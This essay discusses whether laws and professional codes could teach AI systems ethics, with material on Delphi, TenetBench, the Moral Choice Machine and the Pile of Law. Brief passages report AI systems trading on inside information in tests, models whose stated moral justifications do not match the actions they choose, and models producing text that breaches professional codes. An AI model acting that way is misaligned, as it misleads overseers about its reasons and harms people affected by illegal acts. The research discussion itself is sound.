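# Teaching machines ethics from laws and codes of conduct

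## Laws, codes of conduct and what a machine could learn from them

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how a computer system could tell acceptable conduct from unacceptable conduct. To learn this, a system needs supervision, which is anything that marks some outputs as better than others. Supervision can be text to imitate, labels, graded answers or examples to follow. Some researchers have used the moral opinions of ordinary people, and some companies have written their own lists of principles. Laws and codes of conduct are another possible source. Many already exist, and people wrote them to direct conduct, often after a dispute had shown what happens without a rule.

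In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) call the wider project of designing AI systems to follow legal rules, principles and methods "legal alignment". They argue that research on AI alignment, which tries to specify how AI systems should act and to make them act that way, has generally overlooked law. The narrower question of whether legal texts can also be used to supervise moral reasoning depends a good deal on what the texts contain.

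### The texts

A statute is a law passed by a legislature, and it usually sets general rules, such as what counts as theft or when a landlord may evict a tenant. A regulation is a more detailed rule that a government agency makes under powers given by a statute. A court's written decision normally states the facts of a case, the outcome and the reasons for it. When several judges hear a case together, one who disagrees may add a dissent, which argues for a different result on the same facts. In many legal systems, a decision also guides or binds later courts that face similar facts, and lawyers call such a decision a precedent. A learning system can get a situation, a verdict and an argument from a court decision, but only a rule from a statute. A legal corpus is a collection of any of these documents used as data.

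Kolt and colleagues see this accumulation of detail as an advantage. Courts test rules in real disputes, and the law becomes more complete as precedents build up. By contrast, the documents in which AI companies specify their systems' behaviour have traditionally been short, with few examples of how to apply them, though the gap is closing as these documents grow.

A code of conduct is a written set of rules that a profession or organisation adopts for its own members. According to *Engineering Codes of Ethics* (Luegenbiehl and Davis, 1992), every major engineering organisation in the United States had one by 1915. *Engineering Codes of Ethics* also describes an ongoing debate over how long a code should be. A short code is easy to remember, and it is easy to get approved because its generality hides disagreement over details. A long code can state its exceptions. The long code seems more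 useful for teaching a machine, since a principle that everyone can agree to gives a learning system little information about which of two answers to prefer.

Codes also differ in how binding they are. Mark Frankel, of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, sorted them into aspirational, educational and regulatory codes, but a single document often mixes these. The American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017) opens with a preamble and general principles, which it describes as aspirational goals, and then sets out enforceable standards. Under the D.C. Bar's rules, lawyers who fail to meet an obligation can face disciplinary proceedings. The comments printed alongside such rules often use "should", and the version that the Kansas Courts publish states that comments give guidance and add no obligations. However, a code's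 wording does not always show how binding it is. *Normative lessons*, an article on the code for Australian doctors, argues that the final text sounded less authoritative than the draft, but its implicit obligations were just as prescriptive.

Most engineering societies do not enforce their codes. Luegenbiehl and Davis call these codes "guides to conscience or public judgment". They make a partial exception for the code of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) in the United States, because states license professional engineers and the society's state branches help regulate them.

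Who wrote the code also matters. In January 1986 Robert Lund, vice-president for engineering at the rocket maker Morton Thiokol, opposed launching the space shuttle Challenger in near-freezing weather. His boss asked him to think like a manager rather than an engineer. Lund changed his mind, and the shuttle exploded during its launch the next morning, killing all seven people aboard. A professional code can require its members to act against their employer's wishes. If an engineer's judgement is overruled and life or property is in danger, NSPE's *Code of Ethics for Engineers* requires the engineer to notify the employer or client "and such other authority as may be appropriate". An employer writing rules for its own staff has less reason to tell them to report dangers outside the firm.

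Some datasets combine different kinds of code. *TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on fifteen Russian-language codes. Some govern professions, such as advocates, notaries and physicians, while others govern the staff of an organisation, such as a deposit insurance agency or a university. Eight set sanctions for breach, five are advisory, one combines sanctions with a ministry's approval, and one is a government decree. A model's overall score therefore mixes duties to the public with internal staff rules, and binding rules with advice.

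### Anatomy of a clause

A clause is one numbered provision of a law or code. Anichkov and colleagues accept a document only if it separates into clauses with an actor, an action, conditions and exceptions. Clause II.1.c of the NSPE code, which is a single sentence about confidentiality, divides like this:

| Part | Clause II.1.c |
|---|---|
| Actor | Engineers |
| Action | Revealing "facts, data, or information", which the clause forbids |
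| Condition | The client or employer has not consented beforehand |
| Exceptions | The law, or the code itself, authorises or requires the disclosure |

An engineer who passes a client's soil measurements to a rival builder breaches II.1.c unless the client has consented. But suppose the client has overruled her warning that a balcony will collapse, and she reports this to the building authority. The exception in II.1.c then applies, because the clause about overruled judgement requires her to notify someone. Nobody could work that out from II.1.c alone, because its exception depends on the rest of the code and on the law, which varies from place to place. Clause III.4 also forbids disclosing a client's confidential information without consent, but it lists no exceptions. A machine given only III.4 might well conclude that the engineer should keep quiet about the balcony.

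A provision's verb also shows how binding it is. Engineers "shall" do some things and "are encouraged to" do others, such as adhering to the principles of sustainable development. It makes sense to label breaking a "shall" as a violation, but it would be strange to label declining an encouragement that way. Many provisions are not usable as rules. A reader working for Anichkov and colleagues went through 745 clauses of professional codes and found that 34 per cent contained no norm and another 14.5 per cent were evaluative but had no content that one could state. These figures rest on one person's judgement, though a second reader who labelled a subsample blind agreed on 88 per cent of its clauses. By this count, nearly half of the clauses give a learning system nothing definite to learn.

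Codes of conduct also change over time. NSPE's record of amendments shows that its board deleted the "When in Rome" clause, a sentence on overseas work, in January 1968. A federal court later ordered the society to withdraw its ban on competitive bidding because the ban interfered with rights that antitrust law protects. A machine trained on a corpus that still contained either provision would learn a rule that no longer exists.

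### How a text enters a language model

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Its predictions depend on a very large set of adjustable numbers, and training is the process of adjusting them. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text. At each point the model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to make the piece that actually came next more probable. Nobody marks anything as right or wrong at this stage, so the procedure treats a statute and a swindler's letter the same way.

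Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, selected set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a person or, in a method known as AI feedback, another model that judges which of two answers better fits a written principle. Kolt and colleagues point out that developers typically write these principles themselves.

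A law or code can enter this process by four routes, and the confidentiality clause could take any of them.

A law or code of conduct can serve as text to imitate. A model trained repeatedly on the NSPE code will give a high probability to "consent" after the words "without the prior". This already happens on a large scale, since pretraining data contain extensive collections of case law, legislation and legal treatises. The training directly teaches the model to continue such documents, and any effect on its conduct has to come from that ability.

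A model can also learn the clause from decided examples, which give a set of facts, a verdict and perhaps reasons. Court decisions have this form, and some professions produce something similar. NSPE's *Ethics Reference Guide* (2021) describes the society's Board of Ethical Review, created in 1954, whose seven licensed members give opinions on how the code applies to particular situations. The board has issued over 500 opinions. An opinion on whether an engineer may report an unsafe building over a client's objection would show a model how the exception works, which the clause alone cannot do.

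The clause can be used as a rule for grading a model's replies. The model drafts two replies to an engineer who wants to share a client's data, a grader uses the clause to choose the reply that asks about consent, and that choice becomes the training signal. Anthropic's original "constitution" for its Claude models, a list of principles for this kind of grading, included some based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and on Apple's terms of service, though Kolt and colleagues note that the revised version does not. In a method called Statutory AI, a model criticises its own answer using articles of a penal code and then rewrites the answer.

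Finally, a researcher can use the clause to test the model, by making a request that would breach it and checking what the model produces. Testing does not change the model unless a developer then trains it on the results. It shows whether the other routes have worked, and the verdict identifies the rule in question.

### Evidence, authority and minimum

Supporters of these methods can mean three different things when they say that laws or codes of conduct should guide a machine, and each claim depends on different facts.

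Laws and codes are good evidence of what is right only if the process that made them tracks right and wrong better than chance and its mistakes don't all lean the same way. Long testing in disputes is a reason for some confidence. Laws that supported slavery and racial discrimination are a reason for much less, because those errors consistently favoured the people with power over lawmaking. Professional codes have changed too. The 1912 code of the American Institute of Electrical Engineers made protecting a client's or employer's interest the engineer's first professional obligation, while the National Society of Professional Engineers now tells engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". The two codes can hardly both be good evidence about what an engineer owes first. Law also leaves most unkindness and much dishonesty alone, so a model that treats "lawful"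 as "right" will have learned something false.

The authority claim assumes less about morality. People who disagree about assisted dying can still agree on what the statute in force permits, and they may have good reason to abide by it even if they think it mistaken. Kolt and colleagues rely on this when they call law "society's best attempt to resolve disagreements" and observe that formal processes can often determine whether an act is lawful even when there is no consensus on whether it is moral. The claim requires that the process behind a rule be legitimate, that the rule reach the people it affects, and that there be some way to tell which rule governs when several apply, but it does not require the rule to be correct. Kolt and colleagues tie legitimacy to democracies under the rule of law, which excludes many of the world's statutes.

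A professional code has even narrower authority than a law. Luegenbiehl and Davis understand a code primarily as a contract between professionals who want to serve a common ideal. Patients and neighbours are not parties to that contract, and neither is a language model. A developer who applies a professional code to a machine therefore needs a further argument for why the code should bind the machine.

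The minimum claim is that law and codes set a minimum and morality may require more. Kolt and colleagues describe legal alignment as a "lower bound", necessary for safe and ethical AI but not sufficient. The professions tend to describe their codes the same way. The D.C. Bar's rules state that they do not exhaust the moral considerations that should inform a lawyer, and NSPE's guide describes a higher duty than compliance with the letter of the law. The claim can hold even where law and codes are silent, because it allows morality to require more than they do. But it also implies that breaking a law or code is never right, which is too strong as it stands. Kolt and colleagues mention the driver who speeds in a medical emergency, and they hold that a well-aligned system would not comply with laws that support genocide. The minimum therefore needs exceptions, and someone has to decide who may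 invoke them. Professional codes also raise a difficulty of their own, because they give a lawyer or physician duties and permissions that other people do not have.

### Knowing a rule, following it and reasoning morally

Even if a legal text were perfect, we would still need to check what a model had learned from it. A model knows a clause if it can state the clause and apply it correctly to a case when asked. It follows the clause if its answers respect the clause when nobody has mentioned it, and its conformance is the degree to which they do. People often break rules they know, so an examination in law or ethics is a poor measure of conformance.

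A model's failure to follow a code is also weak evidence that it doesn't know the code. Anichkov and colleagues sent requests that conflicted with professional codes to fourteen combinations of model and reasoning mode, without showing the models the relevant clause. Eleven produced the conflicting text for most of these requests. They clearly failed to follow the codes, but they may not have known them, or may have known them and not applied them.

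Moral reasoning also requires noticing what matters in a situation, weighing it, and reaching a conclusion because of those considerations, even where no clause in a law or code applies. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) discusses 2026 work by Haas and colleagues, who distinguish moral performance, which is producing acceptable outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them for appropriate reasons. They warn of a "facsimile problem", in which a model copies the surface of moral reasoning without stable commitments underneath.

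Researchers disagree about how far current models have that problem. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reports that when frontier models write their own marking schemes for moral cases, the schemes capture 83 to 89 per cent of the considerations in schemes that people wrote. This is good evidence that the models notice what matters, but weaker evidence about how they act on it. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) tested 13 models and found that nearly all of them, whatever their size, used the language of the highest stages of moral development. In some of them, the stated justification did not match the action they chose. The paper suggests, as an inference from correlation, that alignment training taught the models this rhetoric.

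Court decisions contain more explicit reasoning about conduct than almost any other kind of text. A model trained on a great many of them might learn how judges weigh considerations, or it might learn only to imitate their prose. A model of either kind could refuse to hand over the client's soil measurements, and both would then get the same conformance score. The balcony case would be a better test, provided that the training data didn't already contain the answer.

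## Why law and codes might teach better than popular opinion

The main alternative to law as a source of moral supervision is everyday moral judgement, meaning what people with no special training or role think is right or wrong when they read about a situation. These judgements are cheap to collect, because researchers can pay large numbers of people online to label short descriptions. They also cover manners, friendship and family life, which law mostly does not address. The best-known attempt to teach a machine this way is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021.

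### Delphi

Delphi is a language model that takes a short description of an action and returns a moral verdict. For "killing a bear" it returned "it's wrong". It labeled killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong.

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons for training a machine on people's moral verdicts instead of general principles. The technical reason is that the team thought the AI of the time could not apply an abstract directive to a real case, especially where two norms conflict, as when someone lies to spare a loved one's feelings. The ethical reason is that people have not agreed on the principles of morality, so scientists who chose some would be imposing their own values. The team took its alternative from the philosopher John Rawls, who suggested in 1951 showing many situations to many people,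 looking for patterns in their judgements and stating those patterns as principles.

The technical reason is much weaker now that developers routinely train models against written specifications. Kolt and colleagues note that some systems consult and reason about these documents before they answer. The ethical reason still stands, but law addresses it in a different way, because a scientist who trains a model on a statute did not decide what the statute requires.

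Delphi's training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, holds 1.7 million judgements, which the team converted from existing datasets into questions and answers. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), a later peer-reviewed account, describes the crowd workers who supplied the judgements as primarily educated, white and American. Delphi matched their labels on 92.8 per cent of the examples that the team had held back from training, compared with 60.2 per cent for GPT-3 and 79.5 per cent for GPT-4, both general-purpose models from OpenAI.

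The gap probably overstates the difference in moral sense, because Delphi had trained on judgements from the same sources as the test. GPT-3 rose to 82.8 per cent with some examples in its prompt, and Delphi reached 86.9 per cent after seeing a thousandth of its training data. Much of the score seems to reflect how quickly a model picks up the format and leanings of this crowd's judgements. When GPT-4 gave a different verdict, that showed only that it disagreed with the crowd, which could have been wrong.

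The public found other weaknesses within days. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocide verdicts from the website, which soon added a disclaimer and then terms that users had to accept. Delphi gave a favorable verdict on spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children but labeled spending $15 billion wasteful.

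Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes the team's admission that Delphi also "struggles with judging potentially unlawful actions". The team thinks being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light, but an emergency might, and stealing money to feed one's hungry children is a harder case still. Legal systems have long worked on this problem. Some recognise a defence of necessity, which excuses certain violations that prevent a greater harm, and Delphi could have learned from the decisions applying it.

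Other researchers, including Fraser and colleagues (2022), have probed Delphi for the moral principles behind its verdicts. Its builders tested it with statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They combined 38 rights with 213 groups of people to make about 8,000 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted every disagreement as bias. Delphi disagreed with 1.3 per cent of the statements overall, but with 6.07 per cent of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When the team changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall figure fell to 0.2 per cent. Some of the original disagreements may therefore have been descriptions of the world as it is, since many people in North Korea, for example, lack rights that the declaration gives them.

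The team needed a written declaration to find these errors. More crowd labels might not have revealed them, because a test set drawn from the same people contains the same prejudices. Rawls argued along similar lines in 1971 that ethical theory must "work from both ends", so that principles of justice and common judgements correct each other. Jiang and colleagues accept this and describe Delphi as only the bottom-up half of such a method.

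### Objections to learning from a crowd

*On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) argues that better accuracy would not fix Delphi. Some of its objections concern the data. Every source dataset took at least some of its situations from Reddit, and three took much of their material from a single forum where people ask strangers whether they have behaved badly. The labels also mix moral judgments with other kinds of judgment. Delphi's negative rating of drinking soy milk when allergic to soy is medical advice, and its negative rating of drinking coffee as a Mormon reflects a religious rule.

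Their main objection is to averaging people's moral judgements. The average of many guesses at an ox's weight lands close to the truth because the ox has a weight that can be measured, but nobody can check a moral verdict that way. In some parts of Europe, a majority holds prejudiced views about Roma people, and a model trained on that majority's judgements could inherit the prejudice. Talat and colleagues call this way of deriving norms "populism without democracy". The majority's opinion decides the matter without a debate, a vote or any chance to appeal.

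The ox argument is less decisive than it looks. Jiang and colleagues suggest that if objective moral truths exist, common judgements might converge on them as they are refined. That could work if the judges' errors were independent, but they are unlikely to be in a crowd drawn mostly from one country and one website. Law has to meet roughly the same condition before it counts as evidence of what is right.

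Delphi's builders also insisted that they were only describing people's morality and prescribing nothing. Talat and colleagues reply that "it's wrong" is a prescription whatever the builders intended. They are right about the website, which answered questions about what to do. The objection would have much less force against a system that reported "most of the American crowd workers we asked disapprove", because that is a survey result that users are free to disregard. Delphi gave users no reason to defer to it, and advocates of teaching machines from law believe that law can supply one.

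### The legitimacy argument

Nay (2023), in *Law Informs Code*, argues that surveys, crowd labels and the beliefs of AI developers all lack an authoritative way to combine people's conflicting preferences. Law has one, in the public procedures that make and interpret it. Nay concedes that law partly reflects who has held political power, but argues that law, "if properly parsed", is still the most legitimate record of a society's values that a computer could learn from. He adds that a court's opinion can settle what the right legal label is or, short of that, legal experts can. A researcher whose crowd workers disagree about whether an action is rude can only poll more of them.

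The legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe has a narrower aim. Nay quotes his definition of a law-following AI as a system designed to comply rigorously with some defined set of human rules by using the techniques of legal interpretation. Such a system treats law as something to obey, whereas Nay's would also use it to learn what people value. But a society may keep an old offence on the books that hardly anyone still cares about, and a system that learned values from law might take the offence more seriously than the society does.

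The argument from legitimacy has two premises. The first is that a public procedure gives people a reason to accept a result they opposed. Kolt and colleagues point out that citizens of a democracy can write to legislators, comment on draft regulations and serve on juries. Developers choose most alignment principles with little public input, and many leading reward models, which score answers during training, are not public. The second premise, which is much harder to defend, is that this reason still holds when a developer turns the rule into training data.

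Suppose a developer trains a model on housing statutes and court decisions, and a landlord asks it about evicting a tenant who is ill. The model might reply that the current statute requires thirty days' notice. The tenant can look that up, and the rule has the same authority whether she hears of it from a model or from a leaflet. But the model might instead reply that evicting her would be wrong. It would have extrapolated that judgment from many decisions, much as Delphi extrapolated from crowd labels, and no legislature authorised the extrapolation by voting on notice periods. The law's legitimacy therefore extends fairly well to a model that applies an identifiable rule, but poorly to one that applies a general moral outlook learned from legal texts.

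Applying a rule also involves choices that no legislature made. Kolt and colleagues list several, including which jurisdiction and areas of law the system should follow, which method of interpretation it should use, and how strong the guarantee of compliance should be. An official who applies a statute makes some similar choices, but she is appointed under the law and a court can overrule her. Someone who disagrees with a model's reading of the same statute cannot appeal unless someone creates a process for it, so Talat and colleagues' complaint about Delphi also applies here.

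In reply, Kolt and colleagues propose that outsiders be able to inspect a system's specification and the legal choices behind it, that independent bodies test it, and that it give legally valid justifications for its decisions. They also report a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) to amend the law to impose duties directly on AI systems. A legislature would then have decided what the machine must do, which would partly answer the objection. At present, though, AI systems do not count as legal actors that can have duties.

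The comparative reply seems stronger, because even if a statute loses some legitimacy when it is taught to a model, a document that a company wrote for itself had less to begin with. This is a good argument against leaving the choice to developers, at least on questions that the law addresses, but a weaker one against a better-organised use of popular opinion. Some researchers have collected principles from people who deliberated together in public, which would partly answer the charge that relying on popular opinion is populism without democracy.

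The argument could also weaken over time. Kolt and colleagues warn that if AI systems begin to draft statutes and judicial opinions, they will partly write the law that governs them. The researchers suggest limiting AI's role in lawmaking and keeping consequential decisions with people.

### Disputes, detail and reasons

It is also reasonable to expect better rules from courts than from crowd workers. In court, someone with money or liberty at stake attacks a rule at its weakest point, an opponent defends it, and a judge has to decide what it means for actual people. A crowd worker who labels "ignoring a phone call" hears from neither the caller nor the person called, and loses nothing by getting it wrong.

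But courts only test the rules that someone brings before them. Kolt and colleagues mention tax laws that mainly harm a minority too powerless to challenge them through democratic processes. If these people can't afford to sue either, such a law's long survival is weak evidence of its merits. And a judge usually asks whether conduct was lawful, so even a well-tested rule has been tested more for workability and consistency than for morality.

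The argument from detail is that law gives fuller guidance than the documents developers write themselves. Kolt and colleagues found that one developer's guidance offered only a few brief scenarios for a principle such as "uphold fairness". Law also has methods for resolving conflicts between values, such as balancing tests and proportionality analysis, which is used to judge whether a measure does more harm than its purpose justifies. Anthropic's original constitution for Claude contained conflicting values and little guidance on resolving them, though Anthropic tried to address this in the revised version. OpenAI's specification ranks its rules in a "chain of command", but hard questions of priority remain.

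The detail in law and codes is an advantage over a short constitution, but less of one over a crowd, since 1.7 million judgements are detailed too. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations to test how Delphi handled added context. Its verdict moved in the same direction as people's verdicts in every case, and by the right amount in 74.5 per cent. However, a crowd label does not include an explanation of why the extra fact matters.

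Courts usually publish the reasons for their decisions, and in American administrative law the legality of an agency's decision depends on the reasons the agency gave for it. The premise here is that stated reasons let other people check a decision and apply it to new cases. This advantage extends to court decisions and agency rulings, but a machine that learned only from bare statutes and clauses would have no more access to reasons than Delphi.

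The reasons that judges and models give are not always the real ones. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that current methods for explaining AI systems are often unreliable and fail to capture the real reasons for an output. A stated reason can still be useful, because an overseer can reject an answer that its justification does not support, regardless of what produced the answer.

### Roles and amendment

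Law has separate rules for company directors, government officials and people who manage someone else's money. A lawyer has obligations to her client, her firm and the legal system, and must keep them from conflicting. Crowd labels rarely cover duties that depend on a person's role. As Talat and colleagues observe, Delphi's situations usually concern an arbitrary person with no stated position. An AI system that negotiates purchases for consumers in one place and works inside a government agency in another needs different rules for each, and laws and professional codes already contain many of them.

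Someone must first decide which role the machine has, and this can be difficult. A chatbot that discusses a user's symptoms might resemble a physician, a pharmacist or a well-read friend, who each owe the user different things. Kolt and colleagues suggest holding a system to the rules that would apply to a human doing the same task. This works for a system that only classifies medical images, but less well for a general assistant whose task changes from one sentence to the next.

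One argument for teaching from law is that a legislature can correct it, which also changes what the machine is meant to learn. Kolt and colleagues, citing O'Keefe and colleagues, say that this happens "automatically". Delphi's labels, by contrast, record the views of one group of people at one time, and a developer would have to pay for a new set to update them.

However, when a law is amended, a model trained on the old text keeps what it learned until a developer retrains it or connects it to a current source. Kolt and colleagues accept that training material and tests both need regular revision, and that law often reacts late to new technology. Since legislatures keep correcting the law, it presumably still contains mistakes they have not found. Amendment is therefore a reason to trust the process over decades, but to be somewhat cautious about the version of the law in a training set.

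### Undemocratic states and private codes

As Kolt and colleagues' restriction to democracies implies, the legitimacy argument fails for a statute that a dictator issued. The other arguments still partly hold. A one-party state may have a detailed commercial code that its courts have refined over decades of contract disputes. The same courts are a much worse guide to political crimes, because a judge who fears the government may write whatever reasons it wants. A model could therefore learn something about late deliveries from that state's law, but almost nothing about the ethics of protest. Developers who collect law from around the world would have to decide which parts to trust, which gives them back some of the discretion that using law was meant to remove.

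Proponents of teaching machines ethics from laws and codes object to private companies writing the rules for AI with little public input or scrutiny. A professional code can have the same defect, since the profession's own members adopt it and may protect their own interests. It would be inconsistent to reject a company's specification on this ground and then treat an engineering society's code as publicly legitimate.

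Professions have long experience of their work. In its opinions, the National Society of Professional Engineers' review board applies the society's code to particular situations, so this code does well on detail, reasons and roles even though the public had no vote on it. A code can also gain public authority if a legislature or court makes compliance a condition of holding a licence, because enforcing it is then a public decision.

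### Which claim each argument supports

A fair vote can set a tenant's notice period at thirty days without showing that thirty days is morally right. So the argument from procedure supports the claim that law has authority, but gives little support to the claim that law is evidence of what is right.

| Argument | Claim it supports | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate public procedure | Authority | An identifiable rule in force, and a way to contest the model's reading of it |
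| Testing in real disputes | Evidence | Courts that are open to the people whom a rule harms |
| Fine detail | None by itself | Some other reason to trust the rules |
| Published reasons | Evidence, and some authority | Decisions that people can check against the reasons |
| Rules fitted to roles | Authority within the role | A decision about which role the machine has |
| Updating through amendment | Authority of the current rule, and weak evidence | Developers who keep the model up to date |

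These arguments give little direct support to the minimum claim, which depends on what the rules forbid. Kolt and colleagues give it more practical support by arguing that many of the harms people fear from AI, whether malicious or accidental, are already illegal. Some AI systems have traded on inside information in tests, and unlawful hacking is among the most prominent risks from systems that operate computers. A model that refused to do either would be safer even if its moral views were crude.

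Talat and colleagues reject the whole project of automating moral judgement, but they can imagine machines that follow ethical guidelines without reasoning about them, much as a seat belt protects people without any grasp of ethics. By that standard, a model that declines to trade on inside information has met the minimum, whether or not it has learned why the trade would be unfair.

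## Training on the raw text of laws and codes

The simplest way to use a legal corpus is to add it to a language model's pretraining data. The model learns to predict each next piece of text, and the penalty for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that came next. Suppose a housing statute contains the phrase "the landlord must give thirty days". If the model gives "days" a probability of 0.5 after "thirty", the penalty is 0.69. Once training raises that probability to 0.9, the penalty falls to 0.11.

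To predict the text of millions of legal documents well, a model has to learn more than vocabulary. It can predict the end of a judgment better if it has learned which facts usually lead to which outcome. But a model could predict accurately how courts treat thieves and still help someone steal. Researchers therefore have to test whether raw text teaches a machine anything about right and wrong, and a group based mainly in Darmstadt began doing so in 2019.

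### The Moral Choice Machine

Earlier research had found that programs trained on ordinary text absorb people's stereotypes. Jentzsch, Schramowski and colleagues (2019), in *The Moral Choice Machine*, looked in the same kind of text for people's views about how to behave. Their system uses the Universal Sentence Encoder, which turns each sentence into a list of 512 numbers called an embedding. Sentences with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The encoder was trained on forums, question-and-answer sites, news pages and Wikipedia.

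To score an action, the researchers insert it into ten question templates, such as "Should I …?", "Is it allowed to …?" and "Is it polite to …?". Each question has two opposite answers, such as "Yes, I should" and "No, I should not". The score for one template is:

score = cos(question, "yes" answer) − cos(question, "no" answer)

Here cos is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The action's overall score is the average over the ten templates. A positive score means the action is closer to the approving answers.

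In this example with invented numbers, each embedding has length 1 and contains two numbers instead of 512, so cosine similarity is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers. "Should I report a colleague?" is (0.8, 0.6), "Yes, I should" is (1, 0) and "No, I should not" is (0, 1). The question's similarity to "yes" is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8, and its similarity to "no" is 0.6, so this template scores 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2. If "Is it allowed to report a colleague?" scores +0.3 and "Is it polite to report a colleague?" scores −0.2, the average of the three is +0.1.

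That average mixes what is permitted with what is polite, which laws and codes treat separately. For example, an engineer may have a duty to report a colleague even if doing so seems rude.

The researchers first checked the score on 100 verbs they had picked by a separate method for their very positive or negative associations. The 50 positive verbs averaged −0.007 and the 50 negative ones −0.369, so the system separated the groups well, though not at zero. But the scale seems to measure pleasantness at least as much as morality, since the positive verbs included "brunch" and "cuddle", and the negative ones included "rot" and "suppurate" alongside "murder".

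In an extended version, *The Moral Choice Machine*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2020) scored whole phrases. Killing time scored positive and killing people negative, a distinction that a system looking only at the verb could not make. Other results were much worse. "Torture prisoners" was among the 25 most positive phrases, and eating animal products scored below killing people. Adding seven flattering adjectives to "harm people", from "good" and "nice" to "sweet" and "funny", raised its score from −0.058 to +0.019, although no legal system treats assault as more acceptable when the victim is likeable.

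The team also retrained the encoder on texts from different periods and of different kinds. The retraining task was mainly to predict a sentence's neighbours, so the encoder picked up how each collection used its words. Some of the results were:

| Texts | Sentences | Actions that the scores favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters news, 1987 | 107 thousand | Marrying and becoming a good parent |
| Reuters news, 1996–97 | 11.7 million | Marrying and becoming a good parent |
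| Reuters news, 2008–09 | 12.1 million | Going to work and school, which gained importance while marriage and parenthood lost some |
| Books, 1800–1899 | 231 million | Loving one's parents, more strongly than in the news |
| Four religious books and the constitutions of 193 countries | 168 thousand | Going to church, having a life partner and trusting strangers |

Killing people and stealing money scored extremely badly in every collection. This is some evidence that raw text contains both widely shared prohibitions and the attitudes of its time.

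The study provides little evidence about law specifically, because it pooled the constitutions with the Bible, the Quran, the Book of Mormon and a Buddhist text. Going to church probably ranked high because of the religious books, since constitutions seldom call for it. The scores also shifted for actions that a collection never mentioned, so a researcher could get a "constitutional" view of an action that no constitution discusses.

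### The Pile of Law

Two years later, *Pile of Law* (2022) made legal text available on a far larger scale. Its open dataset holds about 256 gigabytes from 35 sources, including court opinions, contracts, administrative rules and legislative records. Its builders wanted to supply legal text for training and to learn from law how to clean training data in general.

Developers had been removing abuse and private information from web text with improvised filters that ignored context. Courts have long faced a similar problem. The public has an interest in reading their decisions, but some people named in them need protection, so courts let certain parties appear under a pseudonym. The team used these choices to train a filter that predicts when a text should hide someone's name.

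This is a modest but sensible use of law as supervision. The courts had already decided whether to use a name or a pseudonym, and the published text shows which they chose. However, the filter learns what courts did, which may differ from what they should have done. If judges granted pseudonyms more readily to some kinds of people than to others, the filter would probably do the same.

Developers also use toxicity filters, which score text for offensiveness, to remove the worst passages. Legal text could easily mislead a filter that looks only at wording. In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), the US Supreme Court held that Black Americans could not be citizens. In *Loving v. Virginia* (1967), the same court struck down a ban on interracial marriage, and its opinion quotes the ban. A filter could score that quotation as more offensive than the formal prose of *Dred Scott*. A developer who deleted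 the highest-scoring passages first would then remove part of a decision against racial discrimination before removing any of one of the most notorious decisions in favour of it.

### Repealed, overruled and losing texts

A filter of that kind would ignore that the court in *Loving* was quoting a law in order to strike it down. Next-word prediction has a related weakness, because it penalizes wrong predictions equally whatever the text's legal standing. A dissent trains the model in the same way as the majority opinion that defeated it, and so does a brief written by one party's lawyers to argue their client's case, even if the court rejected every argument in it. A model can also learn how to commit a fraud from a prosecutor's description of it as easily as it learns the condemnation.

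Sometimes the surrounding words show a text's legal status. A dissent usually has a heading, and a brief normally names the party that filed it, so a model can learn to continue a dissent differently from a brief. But developers often cut long documents into pieces for training, which may put the heading in one piece and most of the argument in another.

Changes in the law are harder to handle, because no document can include what happened after its publication. *Dred Scott* reads as settled law, and a model can learn only from other documents that constitutional amendments later overturned it. Thousands of texts discuss *Dred Scott*, so a large model will almost certainly learn this. But a change to the notice period in one state's housing statute may hardly be mentioned outside the statute itself, so a model could miss it.

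The old rule may also appear far more often in the corpus. Suppose courts applied a thirty-day notice period for 60 years and a sixty-day period in the two years since, publishing 100 decisions a year throughout. The corpus then contains 6,000 decisions with the old period and 200 with the new one. A model that ignored dates would favour the repealed rule by 30 to 1. A model that used dates well would do better, but only if they were kept when the data was prepared.

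Deleting superseded texts would be a crude remedy, because courts often explain a new rule by describing the old one, and their reasoning would be left with gaps. A model that had never seen the laws that supported slavery would also have less evidence that a law can be deeply wrong. A developer could instead label every document with its date, jurisdiction and current status. The labels would need checking whenever a legislature or a higher court acted, which would be considerable work for a corpus of 256 gigabytes.

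Kolt and colleagues suggest that systems determining which jurisdiction's law applies could query regularly updated legal databases when they answer. This would keep details such as notice periods current, but it would do less to correct attitudes learned from the training text. If a model had learned from decades of decisions to treat tenants as a nuisance, looking up the correct notice period would not change that.

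### Bias in judicial language

A court decision can be good law and still describe people unfairly. The Moral Choice Machine's method is one way to look for this. Schramowski and colleagues took questions such as "Was the plumber here today?" and compared how similar each was to "Yes, he was" and "Yes, she was". Questions about receptionists, housekeepers and stylists were closer to the female answer, while those about presidents, plumbers and engineers were closer to the male one. The encoder had learned these associations from general text. Researchers could run the same test on an encoder retrained on judicial opinions, or test whether it places names common among Black Americans closer to unpleasant words than it places names common among white Americans.

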